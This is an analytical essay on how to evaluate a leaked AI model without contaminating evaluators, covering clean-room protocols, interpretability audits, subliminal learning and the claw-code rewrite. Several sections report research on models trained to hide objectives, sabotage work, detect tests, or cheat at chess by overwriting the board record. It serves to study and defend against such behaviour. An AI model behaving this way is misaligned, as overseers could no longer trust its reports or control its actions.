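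One team of each kind would not be enough. Even if the description had no effect, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that the informed team spent more time on medical questions than the control team, because people differ. The organisers could instead randomly assign evaluators to six teams and give the description to three of them. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so if the description has no effect, the chance that every informed team spends more time on medical questions than any control team is 1 in 20, which is the usual 5 per cent threshold. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so six teams doing comparable work would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million.

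The comparison also has to separate what the teams test from how they mark the answers. Graders who don't know which team ran each test can re-mark every answer. If the informed teams marked the Swahili answers more harshly than the graders did, but the control teams didn't, the description probably influenced the marking.

The organisers could also give some teams a line picked at random from the same menu, after warning everyone that this might happen. Suppose the random line suggests comparing legal answers for men and women, where the examiners found no difference. If the teams that receive it keep reporting a difference, evaluators are tending to confirm whatever they are told. Fresh questions and independent marking would show whether the examiners had missed a real difference.

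All the teams will have read the same news about the leak, so comparing them shows the effect of the description but not of the publicity. To measure the publicity's effect, the organisers would need evaluators who had missed the news, who may be hard to find after a famous leak.

### Accidents and publication

Sooner or later, an evaluator will open the wrong attachment or hear an examiner talking at a conference. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government catalogue of security measures, has a procedure for information that ends up on the wrong computer. An assigned person identifies the information, reports the spill through a channel it did not affect, isolates the computer, erases the material and looks for other machines it may have reached. People who saw the information are told which rules now apply to them.

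The protocol can copy most of this, but nobody can erase an evaluator's memory. An exposed evaluator stops work and tells the reviewer, not her colleagues, exactly what she saw. The reviewer logs the exposure, tells the team only that it happened, and checks whether she has already passed anything on. Tests that she sealed beforehand remain usable. If she saw the itemised list of Swahili questions, she can no longer design or mark medical tests, but she might still work on an unrelated subject such as hacking. If she saw the weights or a large part of the internal documents, she leaves the evaluating team permanently. She could join the examiners only if the lawyer agrees.

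The final report includes every team's results, including tests that found nothing, along with the sealed plans and any later changes. It identifies which findings began with the description. If only the informed teams found the Swahili gap, the report lists it as a confirmed tip, not an independent discovery.

The provenance record goes with the report, but publishing all of it could reveal the developer's secrets. For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. At the handover, the reviewer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the record so far, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. A regulator who later receives the full record can use the hash to check that nobody rewrote those entries after seeing the results.

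## Can a written description stand in for a trained network?

The protocol assumes that examiners can describe in words what a model does. With ordinary software they usually can, because a program's function is separate from its code. For example, the specification for a routine that sorts a list of names is one sentence, "Return the same names in alphabetical order." Programmers know dozens of methods that satisfy it, and someone who has seen none of them can write another. Anyone can then check the new routine by running it on a few lists, including an empty one and one with repeated names.

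A written description can stand in for a program that sorts names because somebody decided what the program should do before anybody wrote the code. Large programs are harder to specify, but their parts usually have such purposes too, which is why Phoenix could describe IBM's BIOS.

An algorithm sets a language model's weights, so nobody writes the model line by line. A developer may publish a document on how the model is meant to behave, but safety evaluators look for the places where the model departs from it.

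The formula f(x; θ) with every weight filled in describes the network completely and exactly, but writing it out reproduces the leaked file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than 17 million times as much as IBM's 8-kilobyte BIOS. A list of the model's answers to every possible prompt would be far longer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

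The size of the file somewhat overstates how hard the network is to describe. Storing each weight in 4 bits would shrink the file to 35 gigabytes, often with little effect on the network's answers, and even a huge network can in principle compute something simple. A much shorter description may exist, but somebody would have to find it by studying the network.

### Disassembling a network

An engineer who disassembles a program gets a readable instruction for every instruction the machine runs. Weights offer nothing similar, because they only supply the numbers for a long series of multiplications and additions, and anyone who knows the architecture could already write out that series without them. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, try to find larger units in this arithmetic that are meaningful to people.

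Single neurons, the network's smallest computing units, are poor units for a written description because each typically responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for part of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method from their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute is made of 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

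Haiku correctly completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers then suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

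An examining team could put that finding into a functional description, but it covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph has error terms for whatever the replacement model failed to reproduce, and it doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. Unlike a disassembled BIOS, a graph describes an approximation of the original, so somebody has to confirm it with experiments on the model itself.

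### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers have since trained language models to write descriptions of other models' activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used an arrangement that resembles a clean room. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor produce a close copy, ĥ. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

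FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E means the average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pairs trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A few paragraphs can therefore capture most of the variation in an activation, but they may still be inaccurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that claims about the text Claude Opus 4.6 was reading were accurate 64 per cent of the time for its theme, 28 per cent for named entities, and 24 per cent for details.

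The post also describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before the main training, a verbalizer is normally trained on another model's guesses about what a passage would bring to mind. The experimenters gave one verbalizer sensible guesses and another deliberately false ones. The verbalizer and reconstructor that started from sensible guesses scored 0.70. The pair that started from false ones scored 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The reconstructor may also have learned to decode the falsehoods, much as a reader could learn to use a map with every place name consistently changed.

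Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the method itself causes this problem, because a sentence can distinguish one activation from others and still explain it wrongly. An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports their argument. A scoring model ranked the true account of an activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false, the model ranked the true account higher only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

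The describing model can also mix in its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods on factual questions. With Llama 3, the better method answered 64 per cent correctly, the same as an ordinary copy of the model that saw the original text and the question but no activations. The describing model often supplied facts that it knew but the model under study did not. An examining team that used a strong model to describe a weaker leaked one could therefore credit the leaked model with pathogen knowledge it lacks.

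The reviewer could not reliably screen out such errors by asking for confidence ratings. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that answer direct questions about activations, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence these models state does not reflect their internal uncertainty. The methods are still improving. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved performance on auditing tasks, partly by using activations from several layers and positions at once, but they also found that prolonged training could make some of the auditing results worse.

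### An audit with a planted objective

Examiners would combine these tools with ordinary questioning, so it makes sense to test whole audits as well as single methods. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a model a hidden objective and asking teams to find it.

They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly overrate, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. It also acted on some of the other five, which it had not been trained to act on. Lindsey and colleagues found that when asked for a one-line poem, it added a second rhyme about the task itself about 85 per cent of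 the time. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, as well as a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

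This result does not establish that examining leaked weights helps, because the three successful teams also had the training data and may have succeeded because of it. They could search the data for documents about reward models, which a thief who copies only the weights would not have. Each team had either both the weights and the data or neither. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with restricted access.

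Interpretability tools also blur the distinction between weights and data. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, must first be trained on text. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams. Under realistic conditions, an agent working alone found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Both interpretability and searches of the training data were important. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may have worked partly as a way to search the training data.

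Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to separating the two causes. They gave agents a natural language autoencoder trained on generic text, with no access to the documents or the rest of the training data. Some still found the objective. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. This is the best evidence so far that examiners could find a hidden objective from weights alone.

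However, the researchers read activations from the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located features for reward-model biases. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Examiners with an unfamiliar leaked model would not know which layer to choose. The autoencoder also helped agents explain the odd behaviours they found, but it did not help them find significantly more.

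### When a partial description is enough

Evaluators may not need a complete or fully accurate description, because they already have a working model and only have to learn what to test. Even a vague description can narrow their search, though they may waste an afternoon if it is wrong.

Anthropic's own use of these tools supports this argument. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word probably wasn't the cause. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They looked for such data and found it. The descriptions may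 have been wrong in many details, but their repeated references to Russian were enough to lead the researchers to this data.

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate each version 16 times with each set of tools. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. For one version with this behaviour, the agent found it in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance. The features gave the agent a subject to ask about, though they did not show what the model did.

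The agent did even better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs, with a tool that forced the model to begin its answers with many different openings and did not use activations. Across all 56 models, the best tool that did not use activations made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but made no difference or did harm with others.

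This weakens the case for interpretability more than the case for using a leaked file. Someone who has the file can choose how the model's answer begins or drop the chat format, and a public service may allow neither. Examiners could therefore find a behaviour with these simpler methods and describe it to evaluators who could not have used them.

Examiners can also help evaluators design better tests. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations for references to testing. On 10 of 16 evaluations, such references appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, compared with 4 per cent in ordinary programming sessions. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests,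 the rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. If examiners reported that a leaked model recognised a certain style of question as a test, evaluators could avoid that style without knowing anything about activations.

A description that correctly explains the cause of a model's behavior can even lead evaluators to test for habits that the examiners never observed. For example, if evaluators are told that a model does whatever reward models are said to overrate, they could look up published work on reward models and test for the other habits it describes.

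### Behaviour the examiners never noticed

The argument for partial descriptions does not cover a behaviour the examiners missed that does not follow from anything they found. In *AuditBench*, one kind of model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The chatting agent rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. Examiners who relied on those tools would have left the behaviour out of their description, and the evaluators would have had no reason to pose as Anthropic researchers.

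The behaviour could be found with the help of another tool, which made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. What a description leaves out therefore depends on which tools the examiners happened to try.

Trying more random prompts is a poor substitute. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. The evaluators would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

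A description can also draw evaluators away from things they would have found on their own. *AuditBench* comes close to testing this. Petri, an automated auditor, held conversations with each model, and the investigating agent could then read summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations. With the summaries, the agent identified models that deferred to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. Across all the behaviours, its success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent.

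Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that did not. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents without them almost never raised. The AI agents ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and human evaluators might keep a more open mind. Still, the evaluating team would have to reserve some time for tests unrelated to the description.

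Examiners may also notice a behaviour but leave it out of their report. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts and wrote a report on each model. Its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the auditor left out this evidence when it condensed the summaries into reports. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. This is another reason for the reviewer to read the examiners' logs as well as their completed form, which may omit the most serious incident.

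*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer tool, a small set of extra weights that makes a model report behaviours it learned in training. Agents that used it did better on *AuditBench* than agents with any other tool tested. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that such adapters missed some planted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. Their own version detected all seven behaviours they planted, but it uses the dataset that produced the behaviour, which a leak of weights alone would not include.

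If a description mentions no danger, evaluators should treat this as weak evidence of safety. Suppose they initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a particular hidden behaviour, and that examiners never report one that isn't there. If the examiners would find a real one 58 per cent of the time, the success rate of the best tool in the main *AuditBench* comparison, their silence lowers the probability to about 10 per cent:

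(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 0.095

On the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22 per cent. With that figure, the probability falls only to about 16 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that using circuit tracing and finding no problem would justify only a very modest change of opinion.

The examining team can at least estimate how much it misses. Before opening the leaked file, it could practise on models with planted behaviours and record what share it finds. It could also split into two groups that search separately. If one group finds ten behaviours, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the groups have found 14, so about six remain. The true total is probably higher, because two groups with the same tools will tend to miss the same things.

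### The leaked file and the deployed system

Even an accurate description of the leaked file may be wrong about the product people use, because someone may have compressed the file or copied it earlier in training. The odd language switching in Opus 4.6 occurred in early versions, so a thief who copied one of those would have had a model with a fault that Anthropic was already investigating. Developers usually wait until after the main training run to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a file saved before that step, like the one the *numbat* uploader describes, might answer questions that the finished model would decline.

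The weights also don't include the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. Sheshadri and colleagues gave all their models a system prompt with an invented identity, PRISM-4. They had trained half of the models on documents describing PRISM-4's behaviour, and those models showed the behaviour when the prompt identified them as PRISM-4. An examiner who ran the same weights without that prompt might have seen much less of it. Running the weights alone can also reveal behaviour that a developer's system prompt suppresses.

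Small technical differences may be enough to change a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that said even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. But the result did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service, even though the researchers worked for Anthropic and had the right model and prompt. The behaviour turned out to depend on the exact wording, the settings for choosing each word, and tiny numerical differences in the computation. Examiners with a leaked copy would know less about how the developer runs its model, so they would have more trouble explaining such a mismatch.

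Evaluators therefore have to reproduce each finding on the deployed system before they report it as a fact about that system. The examiners can make this easier by stating the finding as a prediction about the model's answers. Evaluators who can only use a public service can easily check whether a model adds a second rhyme when they ask for a one-line poem, but not whether it has internal features for reward-model biases. If the model adds the rhyme 85 per cent of the time, the chance of not seeing it in any of three requests is only about 0.3 per cent.

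If a prediction fails, the evaluators should report that they could not reproduce the finding and leave it out of their conclusions about the product. The weakness may still be real in the leaked copy, which runs without the public service's filters. If a prediction succeeds, the evaluators have observed the behaviour in the deployed system themselves, so the result no longer depends on the leaked file being genuine.

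## Can contamination pass through model outputs and AI assistants?

A two-team protocol controls what people tell one another. But evaluators also use AI systems to write test questions, run tests and mark answers, and leaked material can affect these systems without any evaluator seeing it. An evaluating team might train an automated grader on text that the leaked model generated, or take advice from an AI assistant trained on leaked documents. Oliver North's prosecutors had a similar problem when they questioned witnesses who had watched his testimony.

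### How a preference passes through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. The effect is known as subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. In a typical experiment, the experimenters tell a "teacher" model "You love owls" and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest, without the owl instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

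The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student model is fine-tuned. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when they adjusted all its weights, but 87 per cent of the time when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each block of weights in just one direction.

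Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + d, where d is a small change. On some input x, the student takes one small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output moves when each weight changes slightly. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. If the student reduces the squared difference with a step of size η, its weights change by

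s ≈ η JᵀJd.

The dot product of the teacher's change and the student's step shows whether they point in similar directions:

d · s ≈ η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds whether the input x is a list of numbers or a cake recipe. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces Jᵀ, and the dot product can be negative.

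The theorem covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many. It also does not give the size of the effect, and the step could be almost at right angles to d. In the owl experiment, only the teacher's instructions change, not its weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. The vector makes the model more likely to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its number lists, the transfer almost disappeared. Removing the corresponding vector from a trained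 student reduced the trait by more than half.

This would also explain why a shared model helps. Two unrelated models represent cats differently, so the numbers that one picks because of its cat vector have no particular connection to the other's cat vector. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Weaker transfer between different models

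Later work has weakened the claim that teacher and student must share a starting point. Tang and colleagues used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose training histories are public, and compared each student with controls that learned from an unbiased model's numbers. They counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any of the controls did, and measured by how much.

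| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The typical gain between different models was small, but one pair of Pythia models with different starting weights and data order produced a gain of 61 points. Many of the largest gains between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so a team would probably notice that something was wrong.

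Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word rather than on the teacher's output text. With this method, a preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own model did. This matters after a leak because anyone who runs the weights can read all of these probabilities, which a public service may not reveal.

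Researchers also disagree about which part of the data carries the preference. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers among its answers and found that the effect fell sharply, which suggests the order matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. A reviewer therefore cannot make a model's outputs safe for training by scrambling them.

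Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a fragile product of adapters, of which LoRA is the usual kind. In their experiments, it peaked at an intermediate adapter size and vanished with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, they found no such peak, and the smallest adapters transferred the most. Tang and colleagues then produced the effect in a small model with full fine-tuning. Calling it an artifact of LoRA therefore goes too far, although full fine-tuning appears to need far more data.

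Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which is more useful to evaluators, is that a student often shows the trait only under the instructions it had in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with those instructions, but in only 12.9 per cent without them. The model's rate before training was 8.9 per cent. Someone who tested that student without the instructions could have concluded that it had learned almost nothing.

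### More than a favourite animal

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits more consequential than a liking for owls can pass between copies of the same model. One experiment used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. The experimenters steered a teacher to cheat and trained students on 100,000 of its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Control students, whose teachers had no steering or random steering, cheated in at most 7.3 per cent.

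The same team trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. The training data contained no names and no French, so neither a reviewer nor a keyword filter would have found anything to remove.

Skills also passed to students, though less completely. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent accuracy on letter counting, compared with the teacher's 95.2 per cent. This experiment is closer to what an evaluating team might do because it used ordinary written answers and did not need the teacher's probabilities. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a small random network, students trained on the teacher's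 chosen words alone learned only the format of the answers.

### Training a grader on leaked outputs

Suppose an evaluating team wants an automated grader for 9,000 medical answers. The team fine-tunes an open model on a large set of the leaked model's answers, which somebody has posted online, to teach it what a competent answer looks like. If the leaked model tends to leave out warnings about doses, the grader may acquire the same tendency and stop treating the omission as an error, even though nobody on the team has opened the weights or an internal document.

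The model could then look safer than it is because the grader misses unsafe answers. If 10 per cent of the answers are unsafe, a grader that catches four-fifths of them would give a measured rate of 8 per cent, while one that catches two-fifths would give 4 per cent. These figures are invented, and the experiments do not show how large the effect would be in practice because none of them trained a grader.

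The risk is greatest if the grader and the leaked model share an ancestor, as they would have if a team had trained a grader from Llama 2 on the answers of its descendant miqu. Outsiders usually can't train a relative of a closed model, but some developers let customers fine-tune their models. Nief and colleagues note that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If a leaked file were an early version of a model offered for fine-tuning, an evaluator could unknowingly fine-tune a close relative of the leaked model.

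Some normally sensible practices would make contamination worse. Teams with small budgets tend to use adapters because they are cheaper than full fine-tuning, but in Feng and colleagues' experiments the hidden preference transferred most through the smallest adapters. Collecting more distinct examples usually improves a grader, but it also strengthened the hidden preference.

An automated test generator could inherit a blind spot in the same way. An AI agent that runs the tests could inherit something like the chess students' willingness to cheat, and might then take shortcuts that make an unfinished test look finished.

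People who only read the leaked model's outputs are not affected this way. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's numbers more likely, and in a closely related network that adjustment also affects the student's preferences. A person who reads the numbers has no such network to adjust. An AI grader's weights also stay the same if it marks an answer in its prompt without being trained on it.

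People can still be influenced by what they can see in a model's outputs. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and the experimenters remove every answer that mentions the country. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the remaining answers contain subtle traces of the preference, and that people can often identify the preference by reading them. An evaluator who reads hundreds of a leaked model's essays may therefore form expectations about the model, but a case manager can log and limit this reading.

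### Assistants that may already know the leak

An AI assistant whose training data run past March 2026 may have learned Anthropic's claim about Mythos from the leaked draft or the news coverage. If an evaluator asks it which tests to run, its answer could skew her choices, just as advice from a security specialist who had read the draft could. The answer may not reveal that the claim influenced it.

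Asahi Linux forbids contributors to use language models in any material way for code, documentation or engineering decisions, partly because of concerns about leaks. Contributors get one warning before a permanent ban. The project's board argues that, given how companies gather training data, "it is not impossible for them to have confidential or leaked material" from Apple or its suppliers. It concludes that a model is likely to reproduce this material if asked the right question, and that the risk grows as the subject gets more specialised.

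The part about specialised subjects is plausible, because a model has few sources to draw on when answering an obscure question, and an unreleased AI model is also an obscure subject. But the policy offers no measurements to justify moving from "not impossible" to "likely". Asahi has other objections to language models, which it calls "Slop Generators", including their energy use and their confident mistakes, so it would probably ban them even if they had never been trained on leaked material.

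ballombe (2025), in *How to check copyright?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, argued that a model trained on all the public code on GitHub cannot be the clean team for any of that code, because it has already had access to it. Another reader replied that the program that trains a model sees the code, while the program that runs it receives only the weights, much as a clean team receives only documentation. The comparison breaks down at the reviewer. Somebody can read a functional description and strike out what must not cross, but nobody can do that with billions of weights.

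The readers also disagreed about how much models memorise. One cited research showing that larger models memorise more. Another pointed out that in the same research, even very specific prompts failed to recover most texts to any significant degree. This reader asked how likely a model was to repeat a text by accident.

Dan Blanchard, who maintains chardet, a Python library that guesses how a text file encodes its characters, used Claude to rewrite it from scratch so that he could release it under a more permissive licence. The work took roughly five days, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Willison (2026) points out in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that Claude had very probably trained on the old version. Blanchard ran a plagiarism detector and found at most 1.29 per cent similarity between the new version and the previous one, compared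 with 80 to 93 per cent between other pairs of releases.

So a model that has learned a program can apparently still write a different one. That is good evidence against wholesale copying in this case, but it does little to reassure evaluators, because a plagiarism detector only compares how two programs are written. An assistant that repeats a leaked fact in new words would score close to zero, even though the fact could bias an evaluator's choice of tests.

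### Claw-code and the "clean-room" label

The leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026 shows how easily someone can claim a clean room when AI writes the code. On March 31, Anthropic published an update that included a file pointing to an archive of the program's full source code, about 512,000 lines. The company attributed the leak to "human error, not a security breach", according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Hours later, Sigrid Jin published claw-code, a Python rewrite he had made with OpenAI's Codex.

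*Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), a preserved copy of an early project page, gives Jin's own account. It calls the result "a clean-room Python rewrite" that copies no proprietary source, but it also says that Jin had the leaked code on his machine and "originally studied the exposed codebase" to understand how it worked. The project's public files included the leaked code until he removed it. The page also describes a command that checks the rewrite against a local copy of the original, and reports that the two now match more closely in file layout, the names of their main parts and their lists of commands.

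The project did not follow clean-room practice. Jin had seen the original, nobody checked a functional description, and the project measured its progress by its resemblance to the leaked code. Exactly what Codex received is less certain. The lawyers Gregg and Koustenis (2026), in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, write that the leaked source went directly into the AI system, and *When AI-Written Code Gets Rewritten by AI* (2026) calls that almost certain. The project page supports this, saying that AI tools drove the whole session, from reading the original's structure to producing working Python. A full log of the prompts would settle what Codex received.

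*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* quotes an unnamed commentator's objection that "the separation is architectural, not cognitive". The Python program is a separate piece of software in a different language, but whoever or whatever wrote it already knew the original. In *Altai*, the separation was cognitive because the programmers who rewrote the company's software did not know ADAPTER.

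The objection does not rule out every clean room staffed by AI. In *Re: LLM based rewrites*, a post to the Linux kernel mailing list, Rostedt (2026) imagined one AI system reading the original and writing instructions for another that produces the new code. He thought this was essentially how human clean rooms work, and wondered whether a court would agree. If both systems are copies of a model that trained on the original, the second has already been exposed to what the first is supposed to filter out. But if the original leaked after the model's training ended, a new session starts without any information about it. Two such sessions could make a cleaner team than people, who can't be reset, as long as they share no files, memory or search tools.

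When Gregg and Koustenis wrote in April 2026, no court had ruled on whether AI can fill the roles in a clean room, and nobody had sued over claw-code. No court appears to have ruled on the project by early December. Anthropic's takedown notices initially disabled about 8,100 repositories, but within hours the company narrowed them to one repository and 96 copies. The Python version was still online at the end of April.

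Anthropic's copyright in the leaked source may be weaker than usual. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, has said that the tool wrote all of his contributions to it over a 30-day period, and US copyright law does not protect work that a machine produces without human creative control. Someone who copied parts of the source might therefore have a defence that Atari lacked, because Nintendo's programmers wrote 10NES themselves. That defence would not help against a trade secret claim. In *Altai*, the appeals court cleared the rewritten program of copyright infringement but sent the trade secret claims back for further proceedings.

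Examiners can also spread a leak by using an AI assistant. Gregg and Koustenis warn that entering proprietary code into an AI tool may breach a contract or misappropriate a trade secret, whatever the tool produces. An examiner who pastes a leaked document into a commercial chatbot gives it to another company, which may keep it or train on it. The examining team should therefore use only assistants that run on its own isolated machines.

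### Reducing the exposure

The simplest precaution is not to train anything on the leaked model's outputs. If evaluators need an automated grader, they can train it on answers that people have graded, or give an existing model grading instructions.

A team that discovers too late that its training data included leaked outputs can borrow the controls from the experiments and train another grader on an unrelated model's answers to the same questions. If human markers agree equally well with both graders, the leaked answers probably did little harm to the marking. The team should run this comparison on realistic answers and under the grader's usual instructions. Asking the grader about its preferences is not enough, because Feng and colleagues found that many student models gave their own name, "Qwen", as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. *Cross-Trait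 Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that checking only for the teacher's own trait can miss patterns among other traits.

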